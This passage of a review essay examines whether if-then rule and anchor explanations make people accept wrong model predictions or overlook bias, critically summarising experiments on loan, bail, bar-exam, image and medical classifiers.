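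After correcting for multiple comparisons, Cau and Spano found no significant differences in correct decisions between these conditions. Before the correction, the results for SHAP weights and counterfactual explanations came close to the strict threshold they had set, but the result for anchors did not. The main test therefore gives no evidence that anchors helped people make correct loan decisions.

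But the share of correct decisions can stay the same while overreliance rises. In the invented lending example, with five right predictions and three wrong ones, this happens if people accept right predictions 6 percentage points more often and wrong ones 10 points more often. Cau and Spano analysed right and wrong predictions separately, and in their summary they highlighted that counterfactual explanations increased reliance on right predictions.

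The experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect of anchors on overreliance. Each group had about 48 people who each judged three wrong predictions, for about 144 decisions per group. Even if all of these decisions were independent, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Since everyone judged the same three wrong predictions, the result also might not hold for other applications.

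The model's confidence had a much clearer influence. The odds that people agreed with the model were more than three times as large when its confidence was high as when it was low. But higher confidence didn't go with higher accuracy in the eight final cases, where the model was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. The researchers had chosen the cases to study these effects, so this doesn't show that the model's confidence was usually misleading. Still, people who relied on high confidence had an extra reason to accept mistakes, whatever explanation they saw.

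### Rules compared with examples and highlighted features

Researchers have also asked whether rules lead to more or less overreliance than other explanations. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, compared three styles of explanation in two online experiments. In one, 659 people identified a handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people judged whether a review was good, average or bad. Each person judged only one case, and saw the model's answer with either one style of explanation or none. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, and was fairly certain about half of its answers and uncertain about the rest. Participants did not see how certain the model was.

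One style showed three similar examples. Another highlighted the parts of the image or the words that had influenced the model. The researchers call the third style "deductive" because it presents the grounds for an answer and how they lead to it. This style is the closest of the three to a rule, but it contained no if-then rules. For digits, it was a computer-generated sentence describing the image, and for reviews, it was a list of important words with weights from LIME.

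The table shows how each style changed the odds that people agreed with the model, compared with no explanation. A value of 1 means no change. A value of 2.7 would mean that agreement rose from 50% to 73%. Asterisks mark differences that were significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| | Digits, model certain | Digits, model uncertain | Reviews, model certain | Reviews, model uncertain |
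|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence or word list ("deductive") | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.7* |
| Similar examples | 3.8* | 3.7* | 1.1 | 2.8* |
| Highlighting | 0.3* | 5.3* | 0.4* | 5.1* |

The rule-like style had the least influence overall. It clearly increased agreement only for reviews on which the model was uncertain, and the other two styles also increased agreement there. Examples increased agreement in three of the four situations. Highlighting made people agree more when the model was uncertain and less when it was certain, which is the opposite of what a user who wants to avoid mistakes needs.

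These figures combine the AI's right and wrong answers. For digits on which the AI was certain, Cau and colleagues also analyzed its wrong answers separately. When people saw examples, their odds of identifying the digit correctly were about an eighth of what they were without an explanation. The researchers conclude that examples were the most persuasive style of explanation, even when the AI was wrong.

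When the model was certain about a digit, the sentences also lowered the odds of a correct answer to about 0.3 times those without an explanation (p = .034), although agreement with the model was practically unchanged. People may have overrelied on the model, accepting more of its wrong answers and fewer of its right ones, which would leave total agreement the same. They may also have rejected the model's answer and picked another wrong digit, since there were ten to choose from, and that would not be overreliance.

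All these comparisons are less convincing because the researchers showed different images with different explanation styles, and used only one right and one wrong answer for each combination of style, difficulty for people and certainty of the model. They did the same with the reviews. If the misclassified digits shown with examples happened to look more like the model's answers than those shown with highlighting, examples would seem more persuasive even if the explanations had no effect. Having hundreds of participants does not solve this problem, because they all judged the same few cases.

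Still, two other experiments suggest that examples are more persuasive than rules. In the insulin experiment, people followed the advice somewhat more often with examples, though the difference was not significant. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people more often relied too much on a confident but mistaken AI when they saw examples than when they saw rules or feature weights.

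Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found contrary evidence in a study of food choices, which compared examples with explanations that stated general rules behind the AI's recommendations. Cau and colleagues report that when the recommendation was wrong, people gave the correct answer significantly more often with examples than with rules. People nevertheless reported more trust in the AI when they saw rules.

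The same study found that the task affected which explanations people trusted more. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's output instead of making their own decision about the food, people reported more trust with examples than with rules. A simulation test can therefore be a poor guide to which explanation people will trust when making a real decision.

On balance, examples seem to be at least as persuasive as rules, but rules may still lead people to accept more wrong predictions than they would without an explanation. For example, if people accept 50% of wrong predictions without an explanation and 70% with examples, rules would increase overreliance at an acceptance rate of 60% but reduce it at 40%. Comparing rules only with examples can't distinguish these cases, because rules have the lower rate in both.

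### Trust in right and wrong predictions

*Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019) seems at first to suggest that explanations protect people from trusting wrong predictions. It reports a pilot study with 20 researchers from various fields, 15 of whom returned the questionnaire. Schuessler and Weiß photographed seven everyday objects, had Inception-V3 label them, and made "anchors" by cutting out the parts of each photograph that supported its label. LIME, not the Anchors algorithm, selected the parts for one cut-out of each photograph, and a person who had labelled the object selected the parts for another.

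Participants first tried to identify objects from the cut-outs alone. They succeeded 75.64% of the time when the cut-out explained a correct label, but only 18.52% of the time when it explained a wrong one. They then saw the original photographs next to the cut-outs and rated how likely they were to trust the classifier with objects of the same type in future. The average rating was 3.89 for correct labels and 2.17 for wrong labels (p < .001). The difference of 1.72 is a very large effect, about one and a half times the standard deviation of the ratings.

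But the researchers had marked the cut-outs that explained wrong labels before asking for these ratings, so participants did not need the explanation to discover the mistake. A loan officer looking at the application of the woman with 640 has no such mark. Most people would also trust a classifier less after learning that it had mislabelled a bottle opener, with or without an explanation. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the cut-outs raised or lowered trust in wrong labels.

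The success rate in the first part was low. A cut-out for a wrong label often did not look like the real object, so a viewer who could also see the photograph might notice the mistake. This could help people catch mistakes in images, but is less likely to help with loans, where they can't check the prediction by looking.

Explanations made by people received trust ratings 28% higher than those made by the algorithm, based on the averages in the paper's results section (3.83 and 2.99). The abstract incorrectly gives this difference as 79%, which is the difference in ratings between correct and wrong labels (3.89 and 2.17).

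Other experiments show that how well people tell right predictions from wrong ones depends heavily on the task. For digits, the odds that people agreed with the model were about 15 times as large when it was right as when it was wrong, but for reviews, whether the model was right made no significant difference to agreement. Most people can read a digit without help, while whether a review is "average" or "good" is partly a matter of opinion. An experiment on digits could therefore find that people reject most wrong predictions with every kind of explanation, because they can see the answer themselves.

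### Which comparisons test acceptance of errors

The results fall into three groups, according to what the researchers compared. Only comparisons in the first group can show whether rules make people accept more wrong predictions than they would without rules.

| Comparison | Experiment | Form of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules against no explanation** | Insulin | Hand-made contrastive rules | People followed more advice in total (p = .049, without one person) |
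| | Income and reoffending | Real anchors | No significant effect on following right or wrong predictions |
| | Loans | Real anchors | No significant effect on correct decisions |
| | Digits and reviews | Generated sentences and weighted words | More agreement only for reviews on which the model was uncertain |
| **Rules against other styles** | Insulin | Hand-made contrastive rules | Slightly less following than with examples, not significant (p = .068) |
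| | Digits and reviews | Generated sentences and weighted words | Less agreement than with examples for digits on which the model was certain |
| | Stock trading | Rule-based explanations | Less overreliance than with examples when the AI was confident |
| | Food choices | General rules | Fewer correct answers than with examples when the AI was wrong |
| **Right against wrong predictions** | Income and reoffending | Real anchors or no explanation | People followed right predictions more often |
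| | Photographs | Cut-outs, not real anchors | Trust of 3.89 for right labels and 2.17 for wrong ones |

In the first group, the insulin experiment and the experiment on income and reoffending seem to disagree, but both results could be true. Unlike anchors, the contrastive rules told people what would have led to the opposite advice, and the insulin participants may have paid more attention to each decision than people working quickly through an online task. Alternatively, rules may have had the same small effect in both experiments, and the insulin result may look larger by chance, as borderline results from small groups often do.

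The larger experiment deserves more weight on anchors because it used real ones and analysed wrong predictions separately. It provides no evidence that anchors greatly increase overreliance or that they help people catch mistakes. Studies would need to test both effects with people who read the rules carefully and, as is usual for loan officers, do not find out after each case whether the model was right.

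## Trust in biased models explained by rules

A biased model treats people differently because of a characteristic that should not matter, such as their sex or race. A model can be right or wrong about a particular applicant whether or not it is biased, so trusting a biased model is different from accepting a wrong prediction. A loan officer who learns that a model is biased and rejects everything it recommends will throw out its right predictions along with the wrong ones. But the two are related, because an officer who knows that the model penalises women has a reason to look again when it rejects a woman's application.

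### A loan model biased against women

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Zhanna Kaufman and three colleagues showed people a loan model of this kind. They trained boosted trees on census records to predict income from age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. These predictions determined who got a loan. In the records, 31% of men and 11% of women counted as qualified. The model approved 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in a test set.

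In the main comparison, 438 participants recruited online each saw one of six displays. The first three were LIME's bar chart and two charts of SHAP weights, called waterfall and force plots. The fourth, ELI5, was a table of feature weights. The fifth, ceteris-paribus (CP) profiles, plotted how the model's output would change if one fact about the applicant changed and the others stayed the same. The sixth showed real anchors with their precision, next to examples of cases that satisfied or broke the rule. The researchers used SHAP's order of features in all six displays, so the anchors may have looked slightly different from the software's usual output.

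All participants saw the same seven scenarios. Three showed a man, three showed a woman, and one showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex. The model approved only one of the two, so an attentive participant could notice the bias in that scenario with any of the displays.

After each scenario, participants answered three sets of questions. The comprehension questions were whether the model would approve the loan, which fact had the most predictive power, and which facts pushed the model towards yes or no. Four yes/no questions, such as whether the model was fair, measured perceived bias. Five more measured stated trust, including whether participants would trust the model to decide on a loan for themselves or for others. The table gives the average totals over all seven scenarios.

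| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| CP profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The type of display significantly affected comprehension (p < .001), perceived bias (p = .004) and trust (p = .03). People who saw anchors had the lowest comprehension, the second-lowest perceived bias and the second-highest trust. The ranking of the six displays by trust is the exact reverse of their ranking by perceived bias.

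Kaufman and colleagues also found that people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (r = −0.28). In their explanation, understanding the model helped people see its bias, and seeing the bias lowered their trust. They used a mediation model, which separates the part of the link between comprehension and trust that runs through perceived bias from the part that does not. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Someone who scored 10 points higher on comprehension would thus perceive 2.7 points more bias and, for that reason, trust the model about 6.3 points less. The rest of the link between comprehension and trust was not significant (p = .49).

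The figures alone don't rule out other explanations. For example, someone who dislikes the idea of computers deciding on loans might call the model unfair because they already distrust it.

### Did the anchors hide the bias?

The comparison had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether anchors raised or lowered trust. It therefore doesn't establish that anchors made people trust the model too much by keeping them from understanding it.

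The comprehension score also puts anchors at a disadvantage. Of the 41.2 points that people scored with LIME, 27.8 came from saying which facts pushed the model towards yes or no, and another 5.7 from naming the most important fact. LIME displays both answers, while an anchor gives neither. Kaufman and colleagues concede that CP profiles are not designed to show the importance of features, and neither are anchors. The low score for anchors is good evidence that people can't read feature weights off an anchor, but weak evidence that they understand the model badly in other ways. When researchers asked people to predict a model's output on new cases, people did not clearly do worse with anchors than with LIME.

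The overall result for trust (p = .03) indicates that the six displays did not all have the same effect, but it does not show which ones differed. A rough calculation from this p-value and the average scores suggests a margin of error of about 7 points for the difference between any two displays. Trust was 3.7 points higher with anchors than with LIME, well within that margin. It was 8.1 points higher with anchors than with SHAP force plots, but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the 15 possible pairs of displays.

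Comprehension also poorly predicts which display people trusted more. The two SHAP charts show the same weights, and people understood them almost equally well, but trust differed by 6.2 points. If the pattern among individuals also held between displays, the 18-point comprehension gap between LIME and Anchors would have made trust in the model more than 10 points higher with anchors. The actual difference was about a third of that.

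### Three follow-up experiments

Kaufman and colleagues ran three more experiments with the same applicants to test whether perceived bias lowers trust. None of the experiments used anchors. The first compared ordinary CP profiles with a version that also showed each feature's effect as a number when people hovered over it.

The second experiment used a new display that combined elements of several others, such as LIME's table and SHAP's bar. One group saw explanations of the biased model, and the other saw explanations of a model that the researchers had constrained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. The constrained model's accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the biased model.

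In the third experiment, both groups saw the biased model. One group's display included additional CP profiles, which the researchers expected to make the bias harder to notice. The other group had a simpler display without axes.

The effects in the table are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added to CP profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
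| Fairer model, same kind of display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| More complex display, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All three results fit the explanation that people trust a model less when they perceive more bias. The second is the most reassuring because people trusted the fairer model more. The third is more worrying because trust rose although the model was just as biased as before. However, the additional charts may have raised trust in another way, for example by making the explanation look more thorough.

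The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the published p-values. With about 76 people in each group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would normally give a p-value of about .2, but the researchers report values below .001 for all the effects on perceived bias and trust. They probably treated each person's answers to the seven scenarios as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so seven of them provide much less evidence than answers from seven people.

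Self-interest was linked to trust much more strongly than any of these changes to the display. In the main comparison, participants who thought the model would give them a loan, or would rightly refuse them one, trusted it 1.26 standard deviations more than the other participants did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a loan officer, who is not applying for a loan, might judge the same model differently.

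### Rule sets that leave out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a more direct way rules can conceal bias. They had people judge a single model through different sets of if-then rules, some of them designed to mislead. The rules described the whole model, so they were not anchors.

The researchers recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first asked them which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or commit another crime. Most students wanted to exclude race and gender. The facts they most wanted to include were earlier jail time and earlier failures to appear in court. The study's model used race and gender but neither of the other two, and it predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants in the test data. The model itself consisted of readable rules,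 so the researchers could also show it to people directly.

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one of three rule sets that described it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The researchers measured each rule set's faithfulness by how often its predictions matched the model's for defendants in the test data.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail time and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
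|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| A rule set | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| A rule set | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| A rule set | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students were about 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw the last rule set as when they saw the model itself. Differences in faithfulness can't explain this, because all three rule sets agreed with the model almost equally often. The reasons students gave also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The students had read a warning that the rules showed only correlations, not what caused the model's decisions, but most of those who saw rules without race and gender still trusted the model.

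Each group had only about ten students, so the 9.1% is one person. If one more student who saw the model had trusted it, the ratio would have dropped from 9.8 to about 5. A gap this wide is still very unlikely to be due to chance. If the first group had 11 students and the last had 9, which fits the percentages, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .001. But the difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so it is unclear whether including the facts that students approved of had any effect beyond that of leaving out race and gender.

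The students had also named the facts they considered unacceptable before they judged the rules, which may have made them pay more attention to race and gender.

The other six students could explore different explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people is too small a sample to show much, but the result fits the idea that the students in the main test trusted the model because they had not seen how it used race.

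A rule set can agree with a model's predictions while leaving out the facts the model uses, because facts about people are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this agreement can even be perfect. If two facts always occur together, a rule about one will match, in every real case, a model that uses the other. A rule can therefore match the model's predictions without faithfully describing how the model treats people.

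An anchor can also be precise without including a feature that users would object to, and users may take its absence as a sign that the model ignores it. But the Anchors algorithm does not favour acceptable features over unacceptable ones, and each anchor is meant to explain only one prediction. The 88% is therefore evidence of how much the choice of features in a rule can mislead people, but not of how often ordinary anchors do.

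### When an anchor names the sensitive feature

Anchors can also expose bias. Ribeiro and colleagues list two anchors for the same model of rearrest:

- IF no earlier convictions, no prison violations and the crime was not against property, THEN not rearrested.
- IF male, black, one to five earlier convictions, not married and the crime was not against property, THEN rearrested.

They conclude from the prominence of race and gender that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. Someone who saw only the first anchor would have no reason to suspect this. Its three conditions are enough for the prediction whatever the person's race, so the anchor is not deceptive, but it does not cover people with a criminal record.

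The second anchor gives good reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it. The algorithm would normally have left out "black" if the other conditions had been precise enough, but anchors sometimes include features that the model ignores. An auditor could check by removing "black" and measuring the rule's precision again. If precision dropped from 97% to 70%, race would clearly matter to the model for people with such records.

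Anchors tests its rules on unrealistic mixtures of cases, which has the advantage of making it harder for a correlated feature to stand in for race. Suppose a lending model rejects all members of one ethnic group and nobody else. The group makes up 98% of the applicants from a certain district and 30% of all applicants. A rule that predicts rejection for everyone from the district would agree with the model for 98% of the real applicants from there. But only 30% of the mixtures Anchors uses to test the rule belong to the ethnic group and get rejected, so the rule fails. A valid rule has to include membership in the group.

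A model that never receives ethnicity as an input can still be biased against an ethnic group if it rejects people from a district that is a proxy for the group. An anchor that names the district describes the model correctly, but a reader who doesn't know who lives there can't see the bias.

A model's bias may also show only in the exceptions to a rule. In an invented example, 1,000 applicants work at most 30 hours a week, 600 of them women and 400 men. The model rejects all the women and approves 40 of the men, so it rejects 960 of the 1,000, and the rule "IF at most 30 hours THEN no loan" has a precision of 96%. The rule does not mention sex, but all 40 exceptions are men. For the loan model in Kaufman's study, the rule "IF female THEN no loan" would be true of 98.6% of the women in the test set and would make the bias obvious. But a rejected woman may have several valid anchors, and the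 algorithm could return one that doesn't mention her sex.

### Noticing bias and acting on it

Even people who notice bias may not correct for it in their decisions. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, 2023) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy for it. The explanations were about the input features and were not anchors. They helped people detect direct bias but not bias through a proxy, and in both cases they tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. Lower stated trust in a biased model, as in Kaufman's study, therefore does not guarantee fairer decisions.

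In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) measured both trust and behaviour, and included a group that saw hardly any explanation. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for simply predicting that everyone would pass.

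Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw these statistics, profiles of similar candidates, and charts comparing the candidate with others. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

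People in the third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and were also more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Their average trust score was 25.3. The group with the least information averaged 16.8, and 12 of its 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly which facts the model used.

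These participants saw no rules, so the results don't show that anchors would have the same effect. For a candidate whom this model fails, an anchor should reveal the bias much better than the charts, because the only sufficient condition is "IF Black and male THEN fail". For a candidate who passes, the anchor would be the empty rule if Black men made up less than 5% of the candidates, and that rule gives no hint of the bias.

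## Why a rule can make a wrong prediction convincing

For several reasons, a rule might make a loan officer more willing to confirm the rejection of the applicant with a credit score of 640. The officer might mistake the rule for an argument that she will default, or misread its precision as the chance that she will. Any explanation might make the system seem competent. A low credit score might sound like such a good reason that the officer looks no further, or checking the prediction might be too much work. More than one of these causes can apply at once, but some may have little effect in practice, since the evidence that rules increase overreliance is only suggestive.

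### A valid argument about the wrong thing

When people know that A implies B and learn that A is true, they conclude B. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* argues that the if-then rules in anchors encourage this step, called modus ponens, and counts this as an advantage. It also argues that people can see at once how to use such an explanation because the step is part of ordinary reasoning.

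But modus ponens guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and the rule about 649 has two possible readings.

| | Read as a rule about the model | Read as a rule about applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | If the score is at most 649, the model predicts a bad loan. | If the score is at most 649, the applicant will default. |
| **Fact** | Her score is 640. | Her score is 640. |
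| **Conclusion** | The model predicts a bad loan. | She will default. |

Both arguments are logically valid. The algorithm has tested the rule about the model, but that rule only leads to the prediction already on the officer's screen. The officer wants to know whether the applicant will default. That conclusion depends on the rule about applicants, which the algorithm never tested. Because "THEN bad loan" can state either rule, it is easy to mistake one for the other. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that "explanation" in this field usually refers to "how a model works, not how the world works".

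This account rests on an argument, with little evidence from experiments with rules. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Compared with a baseline, rules significantly raised scores on five of the six parts of a trust questionnaire, visual explanations on three, and plain-language explanations on one. But all three formats raised total trust, and counting significant results doesn't show that rules raised it more. The study also didn't look at trust in single predictions that might be wrong. In the experiments on digits and reviews, the style that Cau and colleagues called "deductive" was the least persuasive overall, but it contained no if-then rules.

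Researchers could test the deduction account by changing only the wording. Some officers would see a rule ending in "THEN the model predicts a bad loan", and others would see the same rule ending in "THEN bad loan". Neither version would show the rule's precision. If officers accepted fewer wrong predictions with the longer wording, those shown the shorter one probably read it as a rule about applicants.

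### Reading precision as the chance of being right

An officer who sees "precision: 97%" below the rule could easily misread it as a 97% chance that the prediction is correct.

Even someone trained in machine learning might make this mistake. In the older field of rule learning, algorithms learn rules directly from cases with known outcomes. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) defines the "confidence" of such a rule, also called "precision", as the share of cases meeting its conditions for which its conclusion is true. A precision of 97% therefore means that the conclusion was true in 97% of the cases the rule covered. An anchor can look exactly the same and show the same number, but its precision measures only how often the model makes the same prediction when the rule's conditions are met.

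None of the experiments described so far tested whether people misread the precision of an anchor, so this remains a hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), which reports online experiments where people saw pairs of real if-then rules and chose the more plausible one. One experiment used 32 pairs of rules about whether films had good or bad ratings. When people saw only the rules, their choices were uncorrelated with the rules' confidence (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.00). Another group also saw how many films each rule covered and how many of those it classified correctly, and they tended to find rules with higher confidence more plausible (tau = 0.24, p < .001).

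So a percentage next to a rule can make people believe the rule more. That was reasonable in this experiment, because confidence measured how often the rule was true. It would be a mistake to respond to an anchor's precision in the same way.

The same group paid no significant attention to a rule's support, the number of cases that back it up (tau = −0.08). Kliegr and colleagues expect people to overrate rules with high confidence and low support, because earlier research found that people are most overconfident when evidence is strong but scarce. Many anchors similarly combine high precision with low coverage. The comparison is imperfect, because the algorithm can create as many altered cases as it needs to measure precision, however narrow the rule is. But few real applicants with known outcomes fall under a narrow anchor, so nobody may know how often the model is right about them.

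Asking officers how many of 100 applicants covered by the rule will default would show whether they misread precision. Those who misread it would answer about 97. They should also accept more wrong predictions when the stated precision is 97% than when it is 80%. If the size of the number made no difference, the more likely explanation would be that people find any number reassuring. There is some evidence for this. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) reports Lai and Tan's finding that stating a system's accuracy increased trust even when the stated figure was only 50%.

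### Any explanation as a sign of competence

A user may assume that a system that gives reasons knows what it is doing, whatever the reasons are. If so, an explanation that contains no information should affect trust about as much as a real one. Researchers call such explanations "placebic". Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations affected trust about as much as real ones did. Other studies, summarised in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), had mixed results. In one, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when they got a placebic explanation than when they got none. In another, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought the explanation came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine.

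Spillner and colleagues tested explanations that sound informative but have nothing to do with the prediction. They had 80 people guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. The participants then saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and could change their own. For 40 of them, each answer came with an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. When the AI contradicted a correct guess, people switched to its wrong answer 7% of the time with these explanations and 9% of the time without them. Stated trust was slightly higher with explanations, at a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. Neither difference was statistically significant. People rarely changed their answers, so the task may have been a poor test of persuasion.

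A larger experiment also found no clear effect. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs, most of them with help from a model. Some participants also saw a heatmap of the pixels that had supposedly influenced the model's prediction. The heatmap came from the model itself, from a flawed model that also relied on the background, or from a program that highlighted random areas at the edge of the picture, but the predictions always came from the same model.

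None of the heatmaps significantly changed how closely people followed the model, even when its prediction was inaccurate. People rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were, giving the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 and the real ones 5.37. With about 83 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out moderate effects, such as the real heatmaps moving guesses about a year closer to the model's prediction.

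In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never increased stated trust, and they reduced it for the most accurate classifier tested. People did not trust the worst classifier, whatever explanation they saw.

None of these three experiments used if-then rules. Among the studies that did, Lakkaraju and Bastani's suggests that a rule's content can matter a great deal, since far more students trusted the same model when the rules left out race and gender. Giving some officers an uninformative rule, such as "IF the application is complete THEN bad loan", would test the effect of merely having a rule. If it increased acceptance of wrong predictions as much as the rule about 649, the rule's content would hardly matter.

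### Conditions that fit what people already believe

Most loan officers already believe that people with low credit scores are risky borrowers, so the rule about 649 sounds right before anyone has checked it. Kliegr and colleagues discuss two habits of thought that could keep officers from questioning it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and disregard evidence against it. The positive test strategy is to test an idea on cases one expects to confirm it. An officer might think of earlier applicants with low scores who defaulted, and not of those who repaid.

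The review covers 20 such biases, but it only applies findings from psychology to rules and calls for experiments. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports a few such experiments. The researchers chose topics that people could understand but not judge reliably, so that they would have to rely on common sense. A loan officer is similarly able to understand a case but not to judge it reliably.

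People found longer rules about poisonous mushrooms and the quality of life in cities more plausible than shorter ones that covered a similar number of cases (tau = 0.37 and 0.20). Length made no significant difference for rules about films and traffic accidents.

Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misunderstanding "and". Some people take "A and B" to include everything that is either A or B, as in "he invited friends and colleagues". To them, each extra condition seems to make the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. The researchers repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions about the meaning of "and". The preference disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms (tau = 0.28).

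The researchers also had separate groups rate how relevant individual conditions were, and compared these ratings with the earlier choices. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating (tau = 0.31). For mushrooms, the rating of a rule's most relevant property also correlated with the rule's plausibility (tau = 0.27), but the average rating of its properties did not (tau = −0.11). One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make a whole rule believable. Someone reading the nine-condition anchor from the income data might accept all of it because one condition, occupation, obviously affects income.

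These experiments used real rules, but the rules described the world rather than a model's behaviour. The researchers also did not measure whether people followed a prediction. A more direct test would compare two rules with the same form and precision, one about the applicant's credit score and one about the day of the week they applied. If rules persuade because they are plausible, officers should accept more wrong predictions with the credit score rule. If they accept the same number with each rule, one of the other causes is more likely.

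### Agreeing is easier than checking

Some explanations let people check the answer themselves. If a program classifies 8,051 as not prime, the explanation "83 × 97" lets anyone confirm this by multiplying. The anchor "IF the number ends in 1 THEN not prime" might accurately describe the program's behaviour, but it would not help anyone find out whether 8,051 is prime.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help decision makers only to the extent that they allow the prediction to be verified. They propose this theory to explain why earlier experiments were inconclusive, and add that in most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy. This would apply to loans. The rule about 649 doesn't make it easier to find out why an applicant's score is low, but it does give the officer a reason to agree with the model and move on to the next application.

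A study of medical images suggests that experts can also become more confident in wrong outputs when they see more explanation. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists, four of them with more than nine years of experience, to judge how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's prediction. For another third, they also saw scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness, and for the rest they saw example images of each feature as well. The model was wrong about half of the nodules in each set.

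The radiologists were fairly confident in the model's output when it was right, however much explanation they saw, but when it was wrong their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation. For the nodules the model got wrong, their own diagnoses were about as accurate with scores as with no explanation, but less accurate when they also saw the example images. When the model was right, their diagnoses improved with more explanation.

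The study had only six wrong predictions for each amount of explanation. The three sets also contained different nodules, which may account for some of the differences. The explanations were scores rather than rules, and the results have more than one possible cause. The radiologists had only a flat image of each nodule and no patient history, so they could not check the prediction as they normally would. The scores also described features that radiologists themselves use, which would have made the explanations plausible.

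Researchers could separate these two causes by recording whether loan officers open an applicant's credit history before deciding. If officers who see a rule open it less often than those who don't, they are using the rule in place of checking. If they open it just as often and still accept more wrong predictions, the rule more likely affects how they interpret the history.

### When a rule lowers trust

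If plausible rules increase trust, odd ones should reduce it, which could help users notice a bad prediction. Some evidence for this comes from other kinds of explanation. According to *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, Weerts and colleagues (2019) found that people treated charts of feature weights as support for a prediction if the charts seemed intuitive, and as a reason for less confidence if they did not. Kliegr and colleagues describe a "weak evidence effect". In a forensic experiment, people who received weak evidence of a suspect's guilt became less convinced of it. A rule whose only condition seems barely relevant might weaken belief in a prediction in the same way.

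However, an odd explanation helps people catch a wrong prediction only if they notice that it is odd and treat this as a reason to doubt the prediction. Some participants in Chu and colleagues' experiment noticed the strange heatmaps and followed the model anyway. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features but the ages sound mostly correct".

How much a rule should change an officer's trust depends on how often plausible and odd rules accompany right and wrong predictions. Here is an invented example with 100 rejected applicants:

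| | Rejection is right | Rejection is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible rule** | 72 | 16 | 82% |
| **Odd rule** | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| **All rejections** | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Most of the wrong rejections come with a plausible rule, so a plausible rule should raise the officer's trust in a rejection only from 80% to 82%. An odd rule is rarer and more informative, and should lower that trust to 67%. An officer who became much more confident after every plausible rule would be overreacting, including on 16 of the 20 wrong rejections.

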